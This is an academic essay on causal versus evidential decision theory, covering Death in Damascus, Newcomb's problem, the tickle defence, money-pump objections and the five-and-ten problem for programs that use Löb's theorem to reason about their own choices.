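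Frank Arntzenius, whose version is known as deliberational decision theory, kept the equilibrium but dropped the process of reaching it, because he found it awkward that an ideally rational person should pass through a stage of having the wrong credences. Armendt quotes him as saying that "a rational person must always be in a state of deliberational equilibrium". For Arntzenius, the step-by-step model only helps us see that such a state exists. He also identified the state with a *mixed* decision, so on his view someone who acts when her credence in riding is 0.449 performs a mixture of 44.9% riding and 55.1% staying.

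Joyce thinks the steps matter. He holds that an agent should use any free information that bears on her choice, and that her deliberation keeps supplying such information until she reaches equilibrium. If she stopped while evenly undecided and stayed because 5 is more than 4, she would be ignoring evidence she had just gained from the comparison. Once she reaches equilibrium, she is ready to choose and may simply pick either city.

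Armendt would require less than either of them. In his view, causal decision theory always gives correct advice relative to the agent's beliefs at the time. The advice to stay was right when Anna was evenly undecided, and if Death had hurried her, she could reasonably have followed it. Further thought takes time, and finding the exact equilibrium is hard in a problem with many options and untidy numbers. He recommends a shortcut compatible with all three accounts. An agent who sees after a few steps that her deliberation will end in a tie can *just pick*.

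Whichever city Anna picks, she will then think the other would have been better. Arntzenius counted foreseeable regret of this kind against an act, which is one reason he wanted her to choose the mixture. Joyce and Armendt accept the regret because she would feel it in either city.

At equilibrium, her estimates of her chance of survival seem to conflict. She gives herself a 45% chance when she evaluates staying and a 55% chance when she evaluates riding. Yet she also believes that the book is right about 99% of people whatever they do, so her credence that she will survive is only 1%. The status quo has a value of 4.5, but the result she expects is 0.01 × 10 − 0.449 × 1, or about −0.35. A causal theorist can explain the difference. The 4.5 is based on what each act would bring about, given her credences about the book, while the −0.35 is her forecast of how things will go.

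The explanation works for the two cities, but it is less clear how it applies to the indecision itself. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's proposal often relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. If Death can foresee how Anna's indecision will resolve, it seems wrong to value being undecided at 4.5.

### A button that kills all psychopaths

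In 2007 Andy Egan argued that instability refutes causal decision theory. In his best-known example, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live with psychopaths than die. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if he isn't one and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. If s is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth

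10(1 − s) − 100s = 10 − 110s,

which is positive when s is below 1/11, or about 9%.

Paul begins almost certain that he isn't a psychopath and won't press the button, so the causal calculation favours pressing. Egan thought pressing was plainly irrational, because someone who presses should expect it to kill him.

Joyce and Arntzenius reply that Paul has stopped deliberating too early. Suppose 95% of people who press the button are psychopaths and 1% of people who don't press it are. If Paul's credence that he will press is b, then his credence that he is a psychopath is s = 0.01 + 0.94b. He starts near b = 0, where pressing is worth about 8.9. As he becomes inclined to press, s rises, and when b reaches about 0.086 pressing is worth no more than refraining. If he were certain that he would press, pressing would be worth −94.5. So causal decision theory doesn't tell a self-aware Paul to settle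 on pressing. But he can't settle on refraining either, since that would reassure him that he is no psychopath and make pressing look better again. Arntzenius holds that he should be in a state from which he has roughly a 9% chance of pressing, while Joyce holds that he may pick either option.

Armendt gives a simpler answer to another of Egan's examples. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival, and knows that a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. She thinks she is unlikely to shoot, so she probably doesn't have the lesion and would hit him if she tried. Egan objected that causal decision theory recommends shooting even though she confidently expects to miss. Armendt replies that the theory never recommends shooting while she expects to miss. It favours shooting while she thinks she lacks the lesion, and stops favouring it once she concludes from her own inclination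 to shoot that she has it. He adds that the intuition against shooting stops the deliberation at an arbitrary point, since one step later her refraining becomes evidence that her aim is good.

These replies show that Egan misdescribed the theory's advice, but some of the discomfort remains. An onlooker who knows the statistics would be horrified to see Paul pick the button, and would not think he had just broken a tie. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, suggests that risk aversion may explain part of this reaction. The main example is Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater, a predictor who puts $100 in whichever of two closed boxes it expects the player *not* to take. The player can instead take an envelope containing $40. Since the boxes hold $100 between them, at least one has a causal expected value of $50 or more, but many people would take the $40. Many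 would also take $40 over an even chance of $100, and nobody thinks this is a special problem for causal theories. Paul likewise stands to gain 10 or lose 100. Solomon still treats the right response to instability in its pure form as an open problem.

*Smokers and psychos* (Ahmed 2010) concludes that Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against causal decision theory, because anyone whom Newcomb's problem hasn't already persuaded to abandon the theory has no reason to abandon it here. This seems right at least about the onlooker's horror, which comes from comparing people who press the button with people who don't. Two-boxers have always rejected that kind of comparison.

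### Paying for a coin toss

In a case Ahmed offered later, the ride to Aleppo is free and a merchant in Damascus sells coin tosses. For a fee of 1, he will toss a fair coin to determine which city Anna goes to. Death may have foreseen that she would use the coin, but he can't foresee how it lands.

If she tosses the coin, she has an even chance of surviving, so the toss is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If she chooses a city herself, she has a 1% chance. On the evidential theory, either choice is then worth 0.1, so she should pay for the toss. On the causal calculation, staying is worth 10q and riding 10(1 − q). These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, and the toss is never her best option, however small the fee. Ahmed concluded that causal decision theory is false.

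In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu replies that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can foresee everything about Anna but not a coin toss. Lu argues that under several possible explanations, it is no longer clear that she should pay, so a causal theorist could reasonably accept the theory's advice not to pay.

In *Dicing with death*, a reply to Ahmed's paper of the same title, Schwarz points out that a causal deliberator can't settle on either city, so something other than deliberation has to break the tie. From her point of view, this works like a second coin. Whether she should envy the people who paid depends on which of the two coins Death can predict. If Death is never wrong about what he can predict, the average results are as follows.

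| What Death can predict | Undecided causal deliberator | Evidential deliberator |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 4, if she pays for the toss |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal theory does better in the first two rows. Ahmed's argument depends on the third, where Schwarz denies that the theory recommends indecision at all. On his view, no decision or state of indecision is stable there. If Death can foresee how Anna's indecision will end, being undecided means certain death, so going to either city looks better than remaining undecided. Choosing either city is unstable for the usual reason. Paying for the toss is unstable too, because if she is sure she will pay, Death is equally likely to be in either city and she could save the fee by going to one.

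Schwarz finds this a little awkward but not absurd. He asks us to suppose that the fee is both of Anna's arms. If she is confident that she will pay, walking to Aleppo gives her the same chance of survival with her arms intact, and paying no longer looks like the obvious choice. Perhaps we think she should pay only because we assume that *some* option must be rational and can see that going to either city isn't. Causal decision theory might then not recommend any option, or it might need a further rule for ranking states that aren't in equilibrium. Deciding to toss the coin would rank highest on the measure Schwarz suggests. This is the verdict Ahmed wanted, but it would depend on a rule that the original theory doesn't contain.

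In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares think that the causal theory considers too limited a set of hypotheses about what depends on what, and they propose functional decision theory instead. It treats Death's prediction as depending on the output of Anna's decision procedure, so she can pay for the coin without regret.

### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

If Anna's credences change predictably between evaluating an act and performing it, somebody can profit from the change. In the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Death in Damascus*, a seller offers the traveller a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. If Anna treats dollars as utility and is evenly undecided, the ticket looks worth $5.50 whichever city she considers, so she buys it. Once she has chosen a city, her chance of survival is 1% and the ticket is worth 11 cents. The seller can then buy it back for 12 cents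 and keep 88 cents. The ticket would still look like a bargain at equilibrium, so waiting to reach it wouldn't have protected her.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) turns this weakness into a more careful objection. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and Anna may buy one or neither. The seller predicted her choice yesterday and put $3 in each box she was not expected to buy. These predictions are right 75% of the time.

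At least one box contains $3 whatever the prediction. Anna's credence that the first box contains the money and her credence that the second does must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. By the causal calculation, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so she should buy it. But whichever box she buys contains the money only 25% of the time, so on average she loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25. She could have kept her money by walking away, an option with no exact equivalent in Newcomb's problem.

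A causal theorist might object that this expected loss relies on probabilities conditional on the act, which the theory rejects. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added an earlier choice that produces a certain loss. On Monday, after making the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. Anna knows that on Tuesday she will follow causal decision theory, buy a box, and lose 25 cents on average. She can't control on Monday what she will do on Tuesday, so she forecasts it as she would the weather. She pays the 20 cents, although she could have kept the money by refusing both offers.

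Professor Procrastinate also let a forecast of his own later choice decide his earlier one, but he expected to be weak, whereas Anna expects to do what her theory says is rational. On Monday she treats her Tuesday choice as a fact to be predicted, and on Tuesday she treats it as an open option. Nothing happens in between to justify the change. A prediction made between the two days would have done so, as in Newcomb's problem, but the seller made hers before Monday.

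The equilibrium theories don't clearly help. None of the three options is ratifiable. If Anna is sure she will buy one box, the other looks better, and if she is sure she will buy neither, both look full. She can reach an equilibrium in which she is certain to buy and evenly divided between the boxes. Each then looks worth at least $0.50. She is right, and makes a profit, if the seller can't predict which one she will pick, but she loses 25 cents on average if the seller can predict her pick 75% of the time.

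So a defender might insist that a causal deliberator can always be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only needs to do slightly better than chance, and that people are bad at being random. They cite an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost. If the deliberator were a deterministic computer program, a seller who had its code could predict its choice. Even a real coin might not help Anna. If the seller could see her toss it and then emptied both boxes, tossing it would *cause* her to lose, so it would be the wrong choice even by the causal theory's own standard.

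Oesterheld and Conitzer call the original offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. It is harder to dismiss than Ahmed's case, because Anna has a free way out and doesn't take it. One way to change the theory is to have her follow on Tuesday the policy she would have chosen on Monday. She would then never pay the 20 cents, but she would still buy a box when there is only one decision to make. Giving up precise credences deals with both versions. Anna could consider a range of credences about the boxes, including some on which the first is probably empty and some on which the second is, and judge each purchase by the least favourable credence in that range. She would then buy neither box, and she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

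### Forecast or inclination?

Death in Damascus seems to count against the strong thesis. A two-boxer can do without act-credences in Newcomb's problem, but here Anna must compare 10q with 9 − 10q, so she needs q. If q is 0.45, then p is 0.449, by the same arithmetic that fixed Hájek's credence about going to Iraq from his credence that his wife would be worried. So if the thesis rules out p, it also rules out q, and Anna can't do the causal calculation. This also qualifies Joyce's description of act-credences as a kind of epiphenomenon, because q appears in the causal formula and depends on p, even though p itself doesn't appear there.

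Supporters of the strong thesis can avoid this problem, however, by denying that Anna has any act-credence, which also protected her from the seller. She then knows only that q lies between 0.01 and 0.99. If she judges each city by the least favourable value in this range, staying is worth 0.1 and riding −0.9, so she stays. The evidential theory gives the same figures. Judging by the least favourable value is pessimistic, and many people would not want to do it everywhere, but it shows that someone can choose in Damascus without forecasting her choice.

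Someone who accepts Skyrms's model may also wonder whether p is a credence. Anna's p falls from 0.5 to 0.476 because staying looks better to her, not because she has looked at her past journeys or heard any news. Intentions move like that, but credences about the weather don't, and Ramsey's side, as Liu and Price describe it, would call p an intention. On this reading, the model tracks how strongly Anna is inclined towards each city, and Joyce and Skyrms have changed what "credence" means.

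But p must also serve as a forecast in the model. The book's 99% record is for predicting where people go, not how they feel while they are deciding. To get a value for q from her inclination, Anna has to treat an inclination of 0.476 as a 47.6% probability that she will ride, as Death would if he could see it. Her inclination changes for practical reasons, but she then uses the new inclination as evidence of what she will do. This case still involves act-credences even if, as Spohn replied to Rabinowicz, they belong only to a theory of the *process* of deliberation, because the result depends on the process. The hasty Anna and the cautious Anna have the same options, utilities and starting point, but after four rounds riding is worth 4.45 to one of them and 0.47 to the other.

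The dynamic theories therefore refute the claims that act-credences are incoherent and that a deliberator could have no use for them. Armendt defends act-credences by arguing that a rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs the agent has when she makes it, so if Anna has an opinion about what she is going to do, she shouldn't ignore it in Damascus. This does not show that she must have such an opinion, and it does not address the version of the strong thesis that Ramsey's theory supports, on which a credence is whatever her choices among gambles would reveal. She can deliberate to 0.449 and still have no fair price for a bet that she will ride to Aleppo, because a large enough prize would lead her to go there.

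## Newcomb's problem with the box closed: what knowing yourself reveals

In the original problem the large box is closed, but Anna knows the predictor's record and a good deal about herself. Her credence that the box holds the million, q, is still 0.01 + 0.98p, where p is her credence that she will take one box. Anything she learns about what she will do is therefore also evidence about what the box holds. Evidential and causal theorists disagree about whether that should affect her choice, and some evidential theorists think the disagreement disappears once she knows herself well enough.

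### Bad news about the box

On the causal calculation, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q, where q is the probability that the opaque box contains the million, and taking both is worth 1,000 more. Suppose Anna starts with equal credence in each act and revises her credences by the rule that Skyrms took from Nash, with k = 1,000. If p is her current credence that she will take one box, taking both is worth 1,000p more than the status quo (the average value of the two acts, weighted by her credences), so each round changes p to p/(1 + p).

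| Round | Credence in taking one box | Credence in the million | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 0.500 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.337 | 336,667 | 337,667 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.255 | 255,000 | 256,000 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0.108 | 108,000 | 109,000 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Taking one box never looks better to her than taking both, so she ends up practically certain that she will take both and 99% confident that the closed box is empty. This evidence about her own choice lowers the value of both options equally, whereas in Death in Damascus such evidence could reverse her preference between the cities.

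Anna wouldn't have put any money in the box by stopping her deliberation while the million still seemed as likely as not to be there. She would only have known less about what the box held, though she may wish she had stopped.

An evidential deliberator moves toward taking one box instead. If her credence that the opaque box holds the million stays at 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both, taking one box is worth 979,000 more to her at every stage. She ends up nearly certain that she will take one box and 99% confident that it is full. Both deliberators therefore reach a stable forecast, and we can't tell from the forecasts which of them is right.

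The evidential deliberator has assumed, however, that deliberating teaches her only what she is likely to do. It may also teach her why.

### The tickle defence

Philosophers usually introduce this idea with a medical case, the smoking lesion. Susan enjoys smoking and believes it doesn't cause cancer. She thinks smokers get cancer more often because a lesion tends to cause both the habit and the disease. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke, but evidential decision theory seems to imply that she shouldn't, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

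The tickle defence is that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", which Susan can notice before she decides. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of those with it and 10% of those without it have the craving. Suppose also that 80% of people with the craving smoke and 20% of the others do, whether or not they have the lesion. An observer who learns only that Susan smokes should be 74% confident that she has the lesion, against 26% if she doesn't smoke. But if Susan has noticed the craving, she should already be 90% confident, and should stay at 90% whether or not she smokes. Once she knows about the craving, her choice is no further evidence about the lesion, so the craving *screens off* the lesion from the act. Smoking therefore has no downside for her, even on the evidential calculation.

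Ellery Eells extended the defence to Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s. Something about Anna must have influenced both the prediction and her choice. Eells assumed that it influences a rational person's choice by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which that choice is best. Let T be a full description of Anna's beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a *metatickle*. If she knows T, then

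P(million | one box & T) = P(million | both boxes & T).

If t is this shared probability, taking one box is worth 1,000,000t and taking both is worth 1,000,000t + 1,000. Evidential decision theory now recommends taking both boxes, without any appeal to causes. Jeffrey defended a similar view, in which the agent should choose by the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation.

The argument requires several assumptions:

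- Whatever the prediction rests on affects Anna's choice only through her beliefs and desires.
- She believes this about herself.
- She knows what her beliefs and desires are, and how strong they are, before she acts.
- She chooses rationally in the light of them.

Lewis granted that under such assumptions a fully rational agent who knows herself never faces a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides Anna's beliefs and desires may influence her, or she may be unable to tell quite how strong those beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory is demanding too, since it requires people to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and that we should compare the best version of each theory. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare theories, but it helps Anna less, because a good predictor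 could use whatever she fails to notice about herself.

A different objection concerns the first assumption. Players in Newcomb's problem all want money and know the rules, so they don't differ in any craving. *When to take one box, when to take two* points out that they must therefore differ in how they reason, for example in which decision theory they follow. Eells held that a common cause could not affect a rational person's choice of decision rule. The paper replies that his view assumes everyone involved has correctly settled the dispute between the theories, which is hard to believe after decades of argument. If they had, they would all choose alike and the predictor would need no skill.

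Anna could also know her own decision rule. But if knowing it leads her to take both boxes, a predictor who understands people like her will have left the closed box empty, and she will get $1,000, as causal theorists do. An evidential theorist who accepts the tickle defence therefore gives up the one-boxers' favourite argument, that their way of thinking makes people rich.

The defence also changes the problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if nothing Anna knows about herself alters her probability that the predictor is right, given either choice. If she has detected a tickle, that probability is no longer 99% for both choices. So the tickle defence, if it succeeds, shows that someone with enough self-knowledge faces a different problem. It doesn't show that anyone who lacks that knowledge should take both boxes.

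### Thinking past a tie

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how Anna would gain this self-knowledge, and Skyrms showed that she might never gain it. Let d be her credence in the million given that she takes one box, minus her credence in it given that she takes both. On the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth 1,000,000d − 1,000 more than taking both, so it has the higher expected value whenever d is above 0.001.

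Eells and Jeffrey expected her choice to stop being evidence about the box as she became certain what she would do. Skyrms therefore let d shrink smoothly to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Suppose, for example, that d = 3.92p(1 − p), which is 0.98 when she is evenly undecided. One box then looks far better, so p rises. When p reaches about 0.9997, d has fallen to 0.001 and the two options look equally good. If p rose further, taking both would look better and she would move back. She therefore stays just short of certainty, in Skyrms's words "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up sure of taking both only if she starts with p below about 0.0003.

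Eells answered by giving the agent an urge to reach a decision. Huttegger objects that evidential decision theory has no place for such an urge, so this amounts to a new theory. Huttegger argues instead that Skyrms's agent stops too soon. At the tie, d is still 0.001, so her choice still carries evidence about the box. She therefore has more to learn about herself, and the tie is no reason to stop.

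Huttegger therefore drops the link between independence and certainty. Anna's credence still moves towards whichever option looks better, but d now keeps shrinking as long as she deliberates, however sure she is. Suppose d starts at 0.98 and halves in every round. For the first nine rounds, taking one box looks better, and she becomes more confident that she will do so. After the tenth, d is below 0.001, and she starts moving towards certainty that she will take both. Huttegger shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact rule, provided that it has these general features. In his simplest model she finishes with even odds on the million, which he calls an artefact of making her two conditional credences add up to 1. In a fuller model, with a further assumption, she finishes certain that the box is empty.

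Huttegger claims only a partial reconciliation. Anna can expect d to vanish if deliberation keeps producing information and her final beliefs and desires capture everything her choice could reveal about the box. She can't expect this if she thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. Huttegger says an agent acts with *integrity* if her choice rests purely on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she regards as correct. An agent who expects hidden factors to influence her doesn't think of herself as acting with integrity, and the theories may still differ on what she should do. He adds that a causal theorist in this position would take both boxes but "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

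With the usual sums of money, d only has to fall below 0.001, but that is very close to complete independence. If a predictor's extra knowledge of Anna keeps d at just 0.01, taking one box still comes out ahead by 9,000. The reconciliation therefore works only for someone who understands herself almost perfectly.

### Is it a real decision?

Jeffrey eventually gave up trying to solve Newcomb's problem. By 2004 he no longer considered it a genuine decision problem, according to Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005). He compared such problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs in a loop back to its bottom step.

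Slezak agrees and tries to explain the trick. To choose well, Anna has to consider what the predictor did, and that depends on what she will choose. She is in effect playing a game against herself, so Slezak thinks there is no right choice. He also rejects Eells's idea that the prediction and the choice have a common cause. The brain state that *is* her decision, he argues, comes too late to have caused the prediction. She could still change her mind after an earlier state, so a predictor who relied on that state would be using the wrong evidence.

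But a forecaster can use earlier evidence and still nearly always be right, as weather forecasters do, and the 1% of errors can include some changes of mind. The circle isn't vicious either, because every value of p gives exactly one value of q, and both the causal and the evidential deliberator settle. Escher's staircase better describes the person who defies her own forecasts, since she can't settle on any.

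Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue instead that the story combines two different games. In one, the predictor fixes how accurate it is about each choice, and Anna sets the probability that she takes one box, so she should take only one. In the other, the predictor fixes the probability that the box is full, and Anna sets the probability that she takes one box, which is the same whatever the forecast was, so she should take both.

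Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of each kind of player and Anna is equally likely to take one box or both. She then takes one box 99% of the time when the forecast was one box, but only 1% of the time when it was both, so her probability of taking one box varies with the forecast. The two games are compatible only if she is certain to make a particular choice. The conflict arises at any accuracy above 50%, so they consider the usual emphasis on a near-perfect predictor a distraction.

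The mathematics is right, but two-boxers don't have to be playing the second game. *When to take one box, when to take two* objects that this game discards the predictor's skill, which is the whole point of the story. A two-boxer can accept that her choice and the forecast are correlated, because the causal calculation assumes only that her choice doesn't *affect* the forecast.

Another complaint is that a predictable agent has no choice to make. In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie called it pointless to ask what someone should do if her earlier character already determines what she will do, though he softened this for cases in which her character only inclines her. John Pollock thought that taking both boxes would be right if she had a choice, but that a property that predicts even her careful deliberation might force her to take only one. *When to take one box, when to take two* replies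 that if such a property makes her choice involuntary, it does so whether or not a predictor uses it. The complaint would then apply equally to every choice with causes, such as whether to take an umbrella, and would not single out Newcomb's problem.

Joyce answered in 2018 by making freedom part of the problem. According to the same paper, he lists five conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, including that the player is free to choose and that a reliable prediction is made from her brain state before she does. He argues that all five can hold together. In the paper's own version of the freedom condition, players can think again in front of the boxes and come to a different conclusion, whether or not the world is deterministic.

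This seems right, and it fits Hieronymi's point that an outcome can be certain and still depend on someone's decision. Joyce's position doesn't settle which option Anna should take, but it removes one reason for refusing to answer.

### A choice that began before the prediction

Even if Anna is free, her choice may start before she sits down in front of the boxes. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that rational decisions are parts of a longer process. A rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions are consistent with one another over time, so the state of mind the predictor examined also helps cause her choice. They conclude that she should take one box.

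Viger and colleagues compare the choice to a golf swing. The ball is already in the air when the follow-through begins, yet golfers who skip the follow-through hit bad shots. A golfer with a sore shoulder who reasoned as two-boxers do would think that the shot is already good or bad once the club has met the ball, so she may as well stop swinging and spare her shoulder. She would play badly, because a swing that is going to stop early is different even before it reaches the ball. Viger and colleagues think that someone who is going to take both boxes likewise made a different impression on the predictor.

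Viger and colleagues therefore reject the two-boxer's claim that a woman who took one box and won the million would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. If she had chosen differently, they say, her earlier state of mind would have been different too, and the predictor would have noticed. Philosophers call this a *backtracking* conditional, because it supposes a change in the present and works back to a change in the past. Lewis thought we should normally hold the past fixed when we ask what would have happened. Viger and colleagues reply that if she had suddenly chosen differently with the same past, her decision would have been incoherent with her own history, and so irrational.

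If Anna falls ill and sends a friend whom the predictor never examined, their view sensibly implies that the friend should take both boxes, because the friend's state of mind had no influence on the prediction. Anna herself might plan to take one box and switch at the last moment, but they expect the predictor to have seen signs of that too.

Spohn, who denied that agents have credences for their present options, came to a similar conclusion. He placed the decision at the time of the examination, even if the player had not yet thought about the choice, and admitted that this sounded strange. Viger and colleagues suggest treating the player's state at that time as the first stage of deciding, which allows her to change her mind several times afterwards.

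*When to take one box, when to take two* objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. The golf comparison has a similar weakness. A golfer who *intends* to stop early swings badly, but if a shout startles her into stopping just after she has hit the ball, the shot is unaffected. A two-boxer will say that Anna, in front of the boxes, is in the position of the startled golfer. Viger and colleagues also describe the same causal structure as Eells, in which one earlier state causes both the prediction and the choice. The smoking lesion case has this structure too, and there nearly everyone says that Susan should smoke. A common cause explains why Anna's choice is a sign of the prediction, but a further argument is needed to show that this gives her a reason for choosing.

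### How the predictor does it

*When to take one box, when to take two* gives an ordinary causal story that fits the problem and needs only statistics, though Slezak thinks no such story could exist. Suppose 80% of possible players belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. The predictor fills the closed box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then predicts correctly for 77% of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers, well above the 50.05% at which the theories begin to disagree. The predictor could learn how each group behaves by first tricking a sample of people into believing they were playing for real.

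If Anna doesn't know which group she is in, she starts with a 20% credence that it is the smaller one. Taking one box would raise this to 73%, and taking both would lower it to 11%. Her choice is therefore also evidence about the box, and her credence in the million is 77% if she takes one box and 23% if she takes both. But if she knows her group and the predictor's rule, the million is either certain or 13.9% likely, depending on her group and not on her choice. As with Susan's craving, knowing her group means that her choice gives her no further evidence, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both.

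The paper finds this flaw in the story that Viger and colleagues tell to introduce the problem. Their two-boxer is a philosophy student, and the predictor asked her only about her studies. Her classmates have just scoffed at someone for taking one box. She can work out that her closed box is empty, so taking both is right on either theory.

The paper recommends taking both boxes even when Anna doesn't know her group, and supports this with a simpler game in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole city. The predictor fills everyone's closed box if most people there would take only that box, and nobody's otherwise. Anna knows that the share of one-boxers in Toronto is either 80% or 20%, doesn't know which, and considers herself a typical Torontonian. If she takes one box, she should be 80% confident that it is full. The evidential values are 800,000 for one box and 201,000 for both.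 But everyone in Toronto finds the same thing in the closed box, and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so one-boxers can't argue that their choice makes them richer than their neighbours.

Pollock similarly argued that if a genetic test told Anna which prediction to expect, she would take both boxes whatever the result, so she may as well take both without the test. Ahmed replied that the test changes the problem, because her choice is evidence of what is in the box only until she takes the test. His reply is consistent, and an evidential theorist could say the same about Toronto. But it implies that her choice matters only while she is ignorant about herself, which is a strange reason to give up $1,000.

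Sjölander instead asks which decision theory a policymaker should teach people who will face the predictor. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast when people follow causal rather than evidential decision theory. Assume they understand the problem, so causal theorists take both boxes and evidential theorists take one. Teaching the causal theory gains each person $1,000 but costs them $1,000,000Δ on average, so it is better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and earlier education, the lessons don't affect its forecast and the causal theory is better by $1,000. If it also uses body language or brain activity that the lessons have changed, even a Δ of 0.01 makes the evidential theory better by $9,000 on average.

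The threshold is the same 0.001 as in Huttegger's model, but Δ measures the effect of teaching, whereas d measured what Anna learned from her choice. A two-boxer can therefore accept Sjölander's result. She can wish someone had taught her, before the prediction, to take one box, and still think she should take both now.

*When to take one box, when to take two* changes its advice for an almost perfect predictor. It argues that an accuracy such as 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of each player's thoughts, because people's choices can depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. No present technology comes close. The paper assumes a *functionalist* view of the mind, on which a system that works in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of. The simulated Anna would then be conscious too, and Anna couldn't tell whether she was the real one or the simulation.

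If she is the real Anna, taking one box loses $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real Anna's box. Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2 and wants the real Anna to do well. The causal advantage of taking one box is then

½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500.

Causal decision theory now recommends taking one box. With these sums, it does so whenever her credence that she is the simulation is above about 0.1%. If she were sure that she was the real Anna, or didn't care what happened to the real Anna, it would recommend taking both.

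## Five dollars or ten: a program that reasons about its own output

A simulation of Anna would be a computer program, and anyone who had its code could forecast its choice by running it. A program can also read its own code and use it to reason about what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant, who study agents that are part of the world they reason about, use a simple case called the five-and-ten problem to show how this can go wrong. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all that matters is how much money it gets. Nobody has predicted its choice, and neither bill is hidden.

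### A search for proofs

A second program handles the payout. It pays 5 if the first program takes the 5, and 10 if the first program takes the 10. The first program has the code of both, and chooses as follows:

1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5.
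3. Otherwise it takes the 10.

Benson-Tilsen (2014) traces this kind of design to Vladimir Slepnev, who used it in 2011 as a precise model of updateless decision theory. If the search is long enough, the program always takes the 5, even though it seems there shouldn't be a proof that the 5 pays more.

The trouble comes from the program's logic, in which "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So if the program doesn't take the 10, "if I take 10, I get 0" and "if I take 10, I get a million" are both true. Once the program has proved that it will take the 5, it can prove any statement of this kind about the 10. But it takes the 5 only if it has already proved something bad about the 10, so it seems the proof could never start.

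### Löb's theorem

The missing step comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, in which one can state and prove facts about what the system itself can prove. Suppose one can prove, in such a system, that *if P is provable, then P is true*. Löb's theorem says that P itself is then provable. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

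□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem shows that "if P is provable, then P" is provable only when P is. An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so "if P is provable, then P" is true for every P, and one might expect it to be provable for every P too.

Now let P be the statement "if the program takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The argument has eight steps:

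1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the program finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
3. The payout program pays 5 for taking the 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The program doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, merely because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so one can carry it out within the formal system.
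7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. The program finds the proof and takes the 5.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out a similar proof and questions whether it is valid. In the second step, the program proves how it would react to a proof. This may look suspicious, but it follows from the program's code, which makes it take the 5 whenever it finds a proof of this kind. The program doesn't need to assume that its proofs are reliable.

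The argument does have a gap, because Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length, and the program can't search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) closes gaps of this kind with a version of the theorem for programs with limited memory and speed.

### A correct forecast that costs five dollars

In the earlier cases, someone other than the agent usually made the forecast that caused the trouble. An early version of the five-and-ten problem also involved an outsider. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes a program that receives a valid but misleading proof from a malicious helper. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the program finds the proof itself.

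The program has forecast that it will take the 5. Unlike the defier's forecasts, this one is stable, since the program proves it, acts on it and turns out to be right. The program's mistake is to treat its own choice as a settled fact, infer from this that the 10 is worthless, and take the 5 for that reason. More reasoning doesn't help, because every further proof is consistent with its taking the 5. Experience doesn't help either, because the program never takes the 10 and observes the result.

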